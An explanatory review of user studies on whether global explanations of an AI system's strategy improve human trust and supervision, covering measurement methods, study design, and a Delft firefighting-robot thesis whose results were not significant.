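# Does explaining an AI system's overall strategy increase human trust and supervision? Evidence from user studies

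## What global explanations are and how user studies test them

Explainable AI research tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build, use or oversee them. An explanation may cover one decision or describe how the system behaves in general. Supervisors who know a system's overall strategy might trust it more and know better when to step in. Researchers have tested this on volunteers, using simulated rescue robots, cars, video-game players, prediction models and, more recently, agents built on language models. Such tests are rare. Verhagen (2026) reports in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft University of Technology, that under 1% of explainable-AI studies examine how well explanations work.

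### Policy, local explanation and global explanation

A robot vacuum cleaner uses sensor readings, such as its battery charge and the amount of light reflected from the floor, to choose whether to drive on, turn, or return to its charging dock. The rule that determines what it does in each situation is its policy. A programmer can write the policy by hand, or the robot can learn it through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process in which actions with good results earn a numerical reward and the software gradually settles on whatever brings the most reward over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which reviews more than 250 papers, writes a policy π as π(s) = a if the policy returns an action a for a state s, or as π(a|s) if it gives a probability for each possible action.

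A learned policy is often a neural network, so nobody can read its rule by looking at it. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that nobody can check what the robot would do in every possible state either.

Suppose a robot vacuum reaches a black rug, stops and turns away. A local explanation of that turn is that the floor sensor registered a drop, as it would at the top of a staircase. A global explanation describes how the robot behaves in general. The robot turns away from any floor that reflects little light, drives over anything lower than two centimetres, and returns to its dock when the battery falls to 15%. The owner learns from the local explanation why the rug is still dirty. With the global explanation, the owner can also predict that the robot will leave the black doormat dirty and may drive over the phone cable on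 the bedroom floor.

### The forms a global explanation takes

Rules can be stated directly, like the three given for the vacuum, or arranged in a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Saulières counts 88 works that try to make a policy readable in ways like these. In 54 of them, the readable version is the policy itself. The other 34 build a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that imitates a policy too complicated to read. Where the surrogate differs from the original, people learn a rule that the robot does not follow. A policy made of rules from the start avoids this problem but can grow very long. Saulières describes one method that expresses policies as logical clauses and needs so many that the result is hard to interpret.

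A policy summary uses examples instead of words. The owner of the vacuum might watch five short clips of the robot in different situations, such as at a staircase, at a rug, and under a bed. Clips show what a robot does but not why, a limit that *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) acknowledges. Viewers must also work out what the robot does in situations the clips don't show. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) tested this by asking people to predict an agent's actions in states that the summary had omitted. Viewers can also focus on the wrong details. In a pilot study by Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, people who had seen a simulated car crash in its summary tended to match that car with other scenes of crashes, regardless of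 its speed and lane changes. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers summaries useful for visual tasks but inappropriate for systems such as a personal assistant.

Whole-model diagrams show the factors that influence a system as points joined by arrows. For the vacuum, one arrow might run from battery charge to driving speed. *CausalXRL* (2026) showed experts a global diagram like this, together with smaller, local diagrams of individual decisions. On average, the experts rated the global diagram 4.50 for helping them understand the agents but only 3.75 for being sufficient. They rated the local diagrams 4.63 and 4.38. The global diagram did not show whether an influence raised or lowered a quantity. One expert thought this omission was sensible because the direction can change with the situation, so an average would mislead, but added that users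 might still want a rough idea of the direction.

The last form is a plan shown in advance. Before the vacuum starts, its app might display "kitchen, hall, bedroom, dock". A plan covers one whole job, so it is broader than a local explanation and narrower than a set of rules. The owner can correct the plan before any harm is done, but it usually leaves out what the robot will do if the bedroom door is shut.

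### Reasons to expect help, and reasons for doubt

The main argument for global explanations is that they can help people anticipate failures nobody has seen yet. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, imagine a partly self-driving car trained extensively on highways but little in cities. Its owner cannot encounter every kind of traffic while learning how the car drives, so some global information helps in forming a first estimate of how far to trust it somewhere new. The type of information matters. Huang and colleagues observe that a passenger who hears only that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still cannot tell which situations it cannot handle.

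A driver at speed hardly has time to read an explanation of each state and decide whether to take the wheel, so Menkes and colleagues chose global explanations for their work on human takeovers. The driver studies the car beforehand and acts on that knowledge later. Global explanations may also be more consistent. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, notes that local explanations can differ between nearly identical cases, and that people may lose trust when they do.

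The same features have disadvantages. An abstract rule such as "drives over anything lower than two centimetres" protects the cable only if the owner remembers it, notices the cable and connects the two in time, whereas a local explanation already refers to the decision in question. Length also adds to the user's burden, and Menkes and colleagues used summaries of five clips partly because pilot participants had found seven too long. Huang and colleagues name mental burden as the main drawback of their method, which relies on the user to know the task and generalise correctly from the examples.

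It is also unclear which kind of explanation people prefer. Sunny, drawing on earlier work, reports that users often find local explanations more intuitive because they directly concern an outcome that affects them personally. Another publication concludes that people favour explanations of policy over explanations of single actions, but *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), a review of user studies, cites this conclusion as an example of a claim that goes beyond its evidence. A preference for one kind of explanation would not show that it improves supervision.

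### More trust, or trust in the right places

Supervising an AI system means watching it and choosing whether to step in when it decides or acts. Trust and supervision can conflict, because people who trust a system more have less reason to watch it. Automation researchers call it misuse when people rely on a system too much and disuse when they rely on it too little.

Suppose the vacuum makes 100 choices in an afternoon, 90 of them good and 10 bad, and the owner overrides 20. After reading a global explanation, the owner overrides only 8. The owner seems to trust the vacuum more, but the 8 overrides could all be of bad choices or all of good ones.

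| | Overrides | Good choices left alone | Bad choices caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 20 | 75 of 90 (83%) | 5 of 10 |
| After, if the explanation taught the owner where the robot fails | 8 | 90 of 90 (100%) | 8 of 10 |
| After, if it merely reassured the owner | 8 | 84 of 90 (93%) | 2 of 10 |

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI tools, measures appropriate reliance by how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The last two columns are these rates. The number of overrides alone is not enough because it combines overrides of correct and incorrect output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, finds that researchers still confuse measures of reliance with measures of appropriate reliance.

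Appropriate trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Sanneman and Shah hold that explanations should aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that the system's trustworthiness must be the cause of the trust. Researchers therefore usually test for appropriate trust by varying how trustworthy the system is and checking whether people's reliance varies with it. If every participant is given the same reliable robot, a study can record a rise in trust but cannot show whether the explanation would have discouraged anyone from relying on an unreliable one.

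Increasing both trust and supervision is therefore a reasonable goal only where people trust a system less than it deserves. If a robot performs poorly, a good explanation ought to lower trust. An experiment with a simulated firefighting robot nevertheless tests whether explanations increase both, and its results need to be read with that in mind. Helping people trust a system as much as it deserves may also be hard. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) lists seven studies in which appropriate trust proved difficult to reach through explanations. It also matters whether researchers measure trust with questionnaires or behavioural scores, since *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that the trust people report and the trust they act on can diverge.

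### How an experiment isolates the effect of an explanation

In a between-subjects design, each participant experiences one version of the situation. A researcher might recruit sixty vacuum owners, give the rules to thirty of them and nothing to the other thirty, and compare the groups. The researcher assigns people at random, so the groups should not differ in any other way that matters. In a within-subjects design, each participant experiences every version, and the researcher compares each person's responses across versions.

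Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, explain that a within-subjects study needs fewer people, but the order of conditions can distort its results. It needs fewer people because a naturally anxious participant is anxious in both conditions, so the anxiety cancels out. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) could compare two kinds of policy summary with only 20 participants for this reason. Order matters because people may trust a robot more the second time after growing used to it, or pay less attention because they are tired. Counterbalancing, in which half the participants take the conditions in the reverse order, spreads such effects evenly. It works less well when participants can't unlearn what the first condition taught them. An owner who has read the vacuum's rules, for example, cannot forget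 them for the no-explanation round. Some studies mix the two designs, as Huang and colleagues did when they gave each group one type of explanation but had every participant judge both a better and a worse driving policy.

In any study design, the meaning of the result depends on the baseline condition, which is what the comparison group receives. In the main experiment by Menkes and colleagues, 160 participants watched a five-clip summary of a simulated car, built to drive well in three lanes of a highway and badly in the leftmost one. They then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. One group saw a summary that had scored high on a measure of how well a computer model, trained on those clips alone, could predict the car's actions. The other group saw a summary that had scored low. People with the high-scoring summary chose better on the five questions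 that had a right answer, so a well-chosen summary was more useful than a badly chosen one, at least for this car. But every participant saw a summary, so the experiment didn't test whether a summary is better than none, and the low-scoring clips may even have misled people.

A gain means something different with other baselines. When the baseline is no explanation, a gain might come simply from receiving extra information. When the baseline is randomly chosen clips, a gain must come from how the clips were selected. Huang and colleagues used random states as the baseline in one study and only a performance figure, a 95% win rate, in another. When the baseline is a local explanation that is otherwise like the global one, a gain would suggest that the global scope itself helps. An effect found against a weak baseline can also disappear against a stronger one. The recommender paper cites two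 studies of people and AI systems of roughly equal skill, in which explanations did not improve team performance or trust calibration beyond what displaying the AI's confidence achieved.

Researchers then decide whether a difference between groups is more than luck, and most use a p-value. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, published in 2016 for the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The model is usually that there is no real difference. Menkes and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02, so if the two summaries were equally useful, a gap at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time. This does not mean that the summary has a 98% chance of being better, or that the improvement is large. By convention, researchers call a result statistically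 significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

A null result is one that is not statistically significant, and readers easily mistake it for proof that an explanation does nothing. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although its investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, but the data still allowed for a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

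Studies of robots run the same risk. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, show that a between-subjects study needs 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, a difference of half a standard deviation. With 30 in each, as in the vacuum example, the chance drops to about 47%. Of 68 experimental papers from two robotics conferences in 2019 and 2020, only five reported any calculation of this kind. The 2023 review of explainable-AI user studies found that 88% did not justify their sample size.

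Small samples weaken positive findings too, because the differences that reach significance in them tend to overstate the true effect. For a null result, the more useful figure is the confidence interval, the range of effects that are plausible given the data. If the interval is narrow and close to zero, the explanation probably made little difference to the people tested. A wide interval means that a worthwhile gain in trust or supervision is still plausible, and often a loss is too.

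## Measuring trust and supervision

Even a narrow confidence interval applies only to the outcome the researchers measured. An explanation might change which of a robot's decisions people take over without changing their opinion of the robot, or the reverse. Many studies therefore combine questionnaires with records of what participants did.

### Questionnaires about trust and explanations

Capacity trust and moral trust are the two halves of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, or MDMT, a questionnaire developed at Brown University. Participants rate how well 16 words and phrases describe a robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, sort the items into four groups:

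| Half | Group | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
| Capacity trust | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |
| Moral trust | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |

The score for each half is the average of its eight ratings. Participants who find a word absurd for a machine can tick "Does Not Fit", and researchers then leave that item out of the average. Malle and Ullman (2023) write in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* that participants choose this option more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. The option spares people from giving meaningless ratings, but two moral trust scores can then be based on different words. For example, someone who rates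 a robot vacuum 6 for "respectable" and ticks "Does Not Fit" for the other seven moral items has a moral trust score of 6 out of 7.

The items within each group correlate well with one another. Ullman and Malle report internal consistency between 0.79 and 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. The groups are harder to tell apart. Malle and Ullman found that correlations between them are often above 0.5 and that statistical analysis of the ratings usually yields two factors, not four, so the two halves are safer to interpret than the four groups. A newer version has 20 items and adds a fifth group for benevolence.

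There is less evidence that the scores measure trust in a robot people actually interact with. The HRI Scale Database, an expert-reviewed catalogue, records no reported test of validity in its entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle did test whether the four groups respond separately to gains and losses in trust, using 798 people across 32 conditions, and they present the results as evidence that the components differ. But *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) argues that the scale may not work reliably in real interactions, because participants in the validation work read sentences about a robot's behaviour.

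*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used the scale in a small experiment with a physical humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall. Moral trust fell after the robot violated participants' trust (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust, the capacity half of the scale, was not significant (p = 0.07). Technical problems left usable data from only 14 of the 24 participants. The difference between these p-values is also weak evidence that the two kinds of trust changed differently.

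The scale is particularly weak for studying global explanations because only one of its 16 items, "predictable", closely matches what such an explanation should change. If an explanation raised that rating by two points and left the others unchanged, capacity trust would rise by only 0.25 points. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports a firefighting simulation in which capacity trust had a standard deviation of about 0.9 to 1.3 points. A 0.25-point gain would therefore be only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, too small for even a study with 64 people per group to detect reliably. Scores in that experiment also averaged well over 5 out of 7, which left limited room for a rise.

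Pandeva (2024) cites insensitive measures as one possible reason for the null result in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, a bachelor's thesis that used the same kind of simulation. Besides the MDMT, Pandeva used an explanation satisfaction scale by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues. Participants rate their satisfaction with the robot's explanations from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the score is the average.

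Such a scale can detect that people find explanations unhelpful or incomplete, but not whether the explanations are true or whether people understood them. An owner who reads that the vacuum avoids all cables might give the app the highest rating until the vacuum sucks one up. In a between-subjects study, participants also have no other explanation to compare theirs with.

Hoffman and colleagues also proposed a trust scale. As Sanneman and Shah describe it, its two main questions are whether users trust the system's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. Users answer before and after receiving the system's explanation, so researchers can measure how each person's trust changes.

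### Records of what supervisors do

The disagreement rate comes from the firefighting simulation built by researchers at Delft University of Technology. A robot searches a burning building for victims. It allocates some decisions to itself and others to the participant, who can take any decision away from it by clicking a button. The disagreement rate is the share of the robot's own decisions that the participant takes away. Verhagen and colleagues instead used an agreement rate, the share of the robot's allocations that the participant left alone. Participants can also hand back a decision that the robot had passed to them, which lowers the agreement rate without raising the disagreement rate, so the two rates need not add up to 100%.

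Neither rate measures whether the robot was about to make a mistake. One participant took over a decision because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions", which is an objection to the robot deciding at all, whatever it would have chosen. Someone who takes over may also make the same choice the robot would have made.

Other researchers ask people whether they would take control in particular states. Huang and colleagues used six still scenes from Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Participants first judged in which scenes the choice of move mattered. They then saw examples of how a policy played and said, for each of the six scenes, whether they would take control from it. In a scene that mattered, taking control was correct if the examples had left out that kind of scene or had shown the wrong move in it. This method lets researchers include rare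 and dangerous states as often as they like. However, answering "yes" has no consequences for the participant, and a real supervisor would first have to notice when to step in.

Researchers can also ask participants to choose the better of two agents after seeing an explanation of each. Guessing gives a clear benchmark of 50% correct answers. However, the result depends heavily on how different the two agents are, and a person who knows which of two robot vacuums is better may still not know where the better one gets stuck.

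In a delegation measure, participants decide whether the robot or a person should do a task. Good delegation depends on knowing both the robot's abilities and one's own, so a participant who understands the robot perfectly can still delegate badly if they overestimate their own abilities.

The most direct way to check whether people learned the robot's policy is to ask them to predict its next action. Verhagen and colleagues paused the firefighting task and asked participants what the robot would do next, with four possible answers: move to an office, make a decision itself, pass a decision to the participant, or none of these. A correct prediction does not guarantee good supervision, however. The vacuum's owner may predict that it will drive over the phone cable without realising that the brushes will tear the cable.

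### Three supervisors and twenty decisions

Suppose a robot makes 20 decisions, 15 right and 5 wrong. Supervisor A overrides 2 decisions, both wrong. Supervisor B overrides 8, of which 4 are wrong. Supervisor C overrides 4, all of them wrong.

| Supervisor | Override rate | Errors caught | Good decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
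| C | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |

C is the best supervisor, catching as many errors as B without overriding any good decisions. C's override rate falls between A's and B's, so researchers would rank A first if they treated a low rate as a sign of success, or B first if they treated a high rate as a sign of vigilance.

The arithmetic shows why. Let c be the share of errors caught and f the share of good decisions overridden. Since a quarter of this robot's decisions are wrong, the override rate is

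r = 0.25c + 0.75f

Many combinations of c and f give the same r. C reaches an r of 20% with c = 80% and f = 0, but a supervisor who overrides four good decisions and misses every error also reaches 20%. Someone who ignores the robot and overrides one decision in five at random averages 20% too.

Whether A or B is the better supervisor depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A misses three errors and B misses only one, but B makes four needless overrides. B is therefore better only if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a needless override, which may well be true for a rescue robot but probably isn't for a robot vacuum.

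Measuring these two rates also requires enough robot errors and a way to establish which decisions were wrong. With only five errors, catching one by luck raises a participant's error-catching rate by 20 percentage points, and with no errors, the rate is undefined. Establishing which decisions were wrong is hard when the decisions are moral ones.

### The Delft score for human control

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should stay in control of an autonomous system and bear moral responsibility for what it does. Verhagen and colleagues measure it with a single score made up of five components, each rescaled from 0 to 1.

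| Component | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Exertion of control | Seven ratings of the participant's experience, including time pressure and discomfort with decisions |
| Involvement | Share of correct answers about the fire, the victims and the right course of action |
| Understanding of the robot | Share of correct answers about what the robot did and will do |
| Interaction | Share of correct choices about when to intervene |
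| Moral responsibility | Average of two ratings, one of the participant's responsibility for bad outcomes and one of the robot's |

The total is the lowest of the five.

Scoring the interaction component requires a standard for when to intervene. The robot predicts how morally sensitive each decision is, from 0 to 6. In a survey of 54 people, respondents' comfort with a robot making the decision turned negative at 4.2. The more autonomous of the two robots in the experiment made every decision up to 5.0 itself, so participants scored well if they took over those from 4.2 to 5.0 and left the lower ones to the robot. The component therefore measures whether participants agreed with the survey about who should decide, not whether they caught bad decisions. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is subjective.

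A minimum rule sets the total to the lowest component score, so it favors supervisors with balanced scores. Suppose one supervisor scores 0.9 on four components and 0.2 on interaction, and another scores 0.5 on all five. The first has the higher average, 0.76 against 0.5, but the lower total, 0.2 against 0.5. This ranking makes sense because a person who understands the robot thoroughly but almost never steps in at the right time has little control over it, and extra knowledge cannot make up for that.

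The same rule hides any improvement outside the weakest component. If the first supervisor's understanding had started at 0.6 and an explanation had raised it to 0.9, the total would have stayed at 0.2. In the Delft experiment, understanding set the total in 39% of cases and interaction in only 10%, so an explanation could change when people intervene without changing most totals. Some of the questions about understanding also tested memory for events, such as which victim the robot had found in a certain office, and it is not obvious how a global explanation would help people answer those.

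The rule also depends on 0.5 meaning the same on every component, which is doubtful. A score of 0.5 is a neutral answer on a questionnaire but twice the score expected from guessing on a four-option quiz. For the responsibility component, Verhagen and colleagues do not mention reversing the rating for the robot. Without that step, a participant who accepted all the blame and assigned the robot none would score only 0.5.

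Random error also lowers the minimum. If a supervisor's true level were 0.7 on all five components, and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of the five measurements would average about 0.58.

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, another Dutch team (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) separately measures how much control people feel they have, whether the human–AI team follows official guidelines, and whether it acts in line with the person's own moral values. They tested these measures in a simulation of deciding which patients get scarce hospital beds in a pandemic. They regard compliance with guidelines as only weak evidence of control, because a system might comply by coincidence while the human contributes nothing. Three separate results are harder to summarise than one total,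 but they let readers see which measure changed.

### How inconsistently researchers use these measures

Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis's 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, covers 22 papers, selected from 729 search results, on people making decisions with advice from an AI system. All 22 used behaviour to measure appropriate reliance, but their measures varied widely. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, a measure with the same defect as the override rate.

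Raees and Papangelis also found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance. Suppose a person thinks a loan applicant will repay, the AI agrees, and both are wrong. Under the traditional view, which ten papers used, this is over-reliance because the person followed bad advice. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which excludes this case because the advice changed nothing. This view covers only cases where the person and the AI first disagree and one of them is right. It measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right, and how often they keep their own when they are right. The last two papers used the dominance view, which concerns the AI's influence on the final decision and under which this case is "detrimental reliance".

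Even within the review, over-reliance has two definitions. In the main text it means accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in the appendix counts only decisions that were correct at first and became incorrect because of the advice. The loan case meets only the first definition.

The appropriateness view requires participants to make their own decision before they see the AI's advice, and about nine in ten of the papers had them do so. Someone supervising a robot as it moves through a building seldom commits to a decision in advance, so the traditional view is usually the only option. Under that view, missing an error is over-reliance and overriding the robot needlessly is under-reliance.

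### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Some models of supervision assume that trust governs behaviour. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, for example, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) assume, rather than find, that the more a supervisor trusts a robot, the less likely the supervisor is to monitor it.

There is some evidence that trust affects how much people rely on a system. Sanneman and Shah cite earlier research on automation which concluded that it does, regardless of the system's actual ability. If so, a trust questionnaire might predict how often people rely on a robot but not whether they are right to. The Delft researchers interviewed 22 of their 72 participants, and those who had left decisions to the robot mostly said that they trusted it highly and found it competent, predictable and ethical. However, they gave these explanations afterwards, and people may say they trusted a robot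 when they were really not paying attention.

In the same Delft experiment, however, participants overrode the robot more often when it listed the possible consequences of a decision, but scores on neither half of the trust questionnaire differed significantly between kinds of explanation. Huang and colleagues also found that participants' ratings only partly matched their choices to take control. In both studies, researchers using only the questionnaire would have missed part of what the behaviour suggested.

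Two measures of stated trust can even give opposite results. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) assigned each of 100 participants an AI, a robot or a human as a partner. People relied on the robot slightly more than on the human (a rate of 0.28 against 0.22) and gave it a higher score on the MDMT, a trust questionnaire (3.87 against 3.31). But their trust ratings during the task were higher for the human (3.66 against 3.30). All three differences are between roughly 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, and with 33 or 34 people per group they could easily be due to chance.

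Raees and Papangelis suggest reasons for such mismatches. People may strongly trust a system because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right, and they may rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice. Sanneman and Shah recommend pairing a trust scale with a behavioural measure for this kind of study.

A more specific question might also help. The MDMT measures a person's general opinion of the robot, while an override concerns one decision at one moment. Malle and Ullman note that a single question, "Do you trust X to do Y?", may be enough when Y is specific. Whether an owner rates the vacuum as "competent" is a poor predictor of whether they will pick up the phone cable. Asking whether they trust it to clean the bedroom floor with the cable there would probably predict this better.

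## A firefighting robot that states its general rules

In a 2024 bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Pandeva studied how a robot's explanation of its general rules affects how people trust and supervise it. Forty volunteers each supervised a simulated firefighting robot. Half read messages that included a general rule, and half read the robot's usual explanations of single cases. The groups did not differ significantly in capacity trust, moral trust, satisfaction with the explanations or disagreement rate.

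This is a student thesis from the final project course of a computer science degree. Its supervisors, Ruben Verhagen and Myrthe Tielman, published their own experiment with the simulation a year later. The thesis is still useful because it directly compares global and local explanations and records overrides as well as opinions.

### The burning building

In *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting* (Wu, 2024), participants see one floor of an office building from above. Several of its 14 offices are on fire, and 11 injured people are inside. A robot named Brutus searches the offices, clears debris, puts out fires and carries mildly injured victims to a safe zone. Critically injured victims need a human firefighter, but sending one in may be too dangerous.

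The top of the screen shows six features of the situation:

- resistance to collapse, which is the number of minutes before the building gives way
- the temperature, relative to a safety threshold
- the number of victims
- how fast the smoke is spreading
- whether the team has found the source of the fire
- whether a victim is near that source or far from it

In the version Verhagen and colleagues published, resistance starts at 150 minutes, each lasting six seconds of real time, so a session takes at most 15 minutes.

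Brutus mostly works alone and reports its actions in a chat window. Four kinds of decision are exceptions because lives may depend on them. The first is whether the team should concentrate on rescuing victims or on fighting fires. The second, when Brutus finds a mildly injured victim in a burning office, is whether to evacuate the victim first or put out the fire first. The other two are whether to send in firefighters to look for the source of the fire, and whether to send one in for a critically injured victim.

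Brutus first estimates how morally sensitive each of these decisions is, on a scale from 0 to 6. If the estimate is above a threshold, it asks the participant to decide. Otherwise it decides itself, unless the participant steps in. This arrangement comes from earlier research on firefighting teams, including *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024), a study in which five experts discussed how to measure human control over such a robot.

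### One case and the rule behind it

To build the sensitivity estimates, Verhagen and colleagues asked firefighters in Rotterdam which features mattered most. They then had 54 people rate the sensitivity of situations that combined those features in different ways, and fitted a formula to the ratings for each of the four decisions. For sending a firefighter to a critically injured victim, the formula is

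M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91(temperature lower) − 0.48(distance small)

M is moral sensitivity and R is resistance to collapse, in minutes. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Brutus finds a critically injured victim far from the source of the fire. The temperature is above the safety threshold and 40 minutes remain. The sensitivity is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. This exceeds the sensitivity threshold of 4.2, so the participant decides. A local explanation gives the participant the sensitivity and shows how much each feature contributed to it.

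Suppose Brutus finds a second victim at the same moment, close to the source. The sensitivity is 3.99, so the robot decides. Someone who had read only the explanation of the first case could not have predicted this, because it did not show how much lower the sensitivity would be for a nearer victim.

A true general rule comes from setting M equal to 4.2 and solving for R:

| Temperature | Victim far from the source | Victim near the source |
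|---|---|---|
| Above the safety threshold | Human decides below about 45 minutes | Human decides below about 36 minutes |
| Below the safety threshold | Human decides below about 7 minutes | Robot always decides |

A supervisor who knew this table could predict who would make every decision of this kind. Brutus is more likely to decide by itself when the victim is close to the source of the fire, though many people would probably guess the opposite. This pattern came from the survey respondents' ratings, and a supervisor is unlikely to discover it from a few local explanations.

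However, the table covers only who decides. A participant who has learned it still does not know whether Brutus will send the firefighter in, or whether that would be a good idea. This limit is deliberate, since Pandeva set out to study explanations of "general allocation rules", but it restricts how much such an explanation could help anyone catch a bad decision.

The formula and the 4.2 threshold come from the later published study. Pandeva's thesis refers readers to the project's code for the exact functions and lists only the features each function uses. Those features match the published formulas. The thesis also gives eight example sentences about when the sensitivity is above or below the threshold, and the published formulas with a threshold of 4.2 can reproduce seven.

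In the eighth, the human always makes the decision about looking for the fire's source if there are several victims and the temperature is close to the safety threshold. Under the published formula, this is true only when fewer than 132 minutes remain. The mismatch may not have mattered, because this decision comes up only once in the published task, with 120 minutes left.

The threshold is also uncertain. Verhagen and colleagues gave their own two robots thresholds of 3.5 and 5.0, not 4.2. *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time influence human supervision...* (Ibanez, 2024) gives the student version's threshold as 4.1, which would move the two main cut-offs to about 47 and 38 minutes. However, 4.1 and 4.2 may describe the same rule. If the robot rounds its estimates to one decimal place, any estimate above 4.1 is at least 4.2. Confirming the exact cut-offs would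 require checking the code.

### The general sentences in the thesis

Pandeva listed possible values of every feature, put all the combinations through the formulas, and counted how often the sensitivity came out above or below the threshold. This method did not involve calculating cut-offs like those in the table. Each count became a sentence. One states that when the distance is small and the temperature is high, the sensitivity is below the threshold in 76.92% of cases. Another states that when the distance is large and the temperature is high, it is above the threshold in 30.77% of cases.

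These percentages equal 10 out of 13 and 4 out of 13. The published formula gives those counts for 13 evenly spaced resistance values from 0 to 150 minutes. For a victim near the source, for example, the sensitivity is above 4.2 at the three lowest values (0, 12.5 and 25 minutes) and below it at the other ten.

Once the temperature and distance are fixed, who decides depends on the time remaining, which neither sentence mentions. A participant who reads "76.92% of cases" learns that the robot usually keeps such decisions, but not that the time shown at the top of the screen determines whether it will keep this one.

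The 30.77% sentence has a worse problem. In the same message, Brutus asks the participant to decide because the sensitivity is above the threshold, but the participant then reads that this happens in 30.77% of similar situations. At that rate, Brutus would keep the decision more than two times out of three, so the statistic supports leaving the decision with Brutus.

The percentages also assume that every resistance value is equally likely. In the published task, the temperature passes the safety threshold only when 50 minutes remain. If decisions about distant victims are spread evenly over those 50 minutes, about 91% of them go to the human. The share is still about 82% if the team puts out most of the fires and the temperature drops again with 25 minutes left. If the student version followed the same timetable, participants who believed the 30.77% figure would have expected the wrong decision-maker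 most of the time.

Some of the other sentences are sound. According to one, the sensitivity is above the threshold in 100% of cases when there is one victim, the smoke is spreading fast and nobody has found the source of the fire. The choice between evacuating and extinguishing depends on only those three features, so the sentence describes a single combination and is a correct rule. The margin is narrow, since the published formula gives a sensitivity of 4.24.

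Participants read the robot's general rules one at a time during the session, instead of studying them together in a table beforehand. Each message described a particular case, giving the victim, the office, the sensitivity and the allocation, and ended with one general sentence. Figures in the other students' theses suggest about 13 allocations per session, so a participant would have read roughly 13 of these sentences.

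The baseline messages gave the same details of the case, often followed by a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the sensitivity. In the examples that Pandeva prints, the general sentence appears where the baseline message introduced its chart, so the global group seems to have gained the sentence and lost the chart. If so, the experiment compared adding a general sentence with adding a chart to the same local message. Both groups received explanations, but neither learned the complete rules.

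### Forty participants and four tests

Each group had 20 people. Of the 40, 25 were men and 15 were women, and all but two were between 19 and 24 years old. They first answered questions about their background, willingness to take risks, general trust in technology and ethical views. After a tutorial, they played through the rescue once, with one type of explanation, and then filled in the trust and satisfaction questionnaires. The software logged their interventions.

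The scores did not meet the assumptions of a t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages, so Pandeva used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which depends only on the order of the scores. Pairing each of the 20 baseline participants with each of the 20 in the global group gives 400 pairs. The test statistic, W, is the number of pairs in which the baseline participant has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If the type of explanation made no difference, W should be close to 200.

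| Measure | W | p-value | Pairs in which the baseline participant scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | 169.5 | 0.417 | 42% |
| Moral trust | 163 | 0.323 | 41% |
| Satisfaction with explanations | 174.5 | 0.498 | 44% |
| Disagreement rate | 230.5 | 0.329 | 58% |

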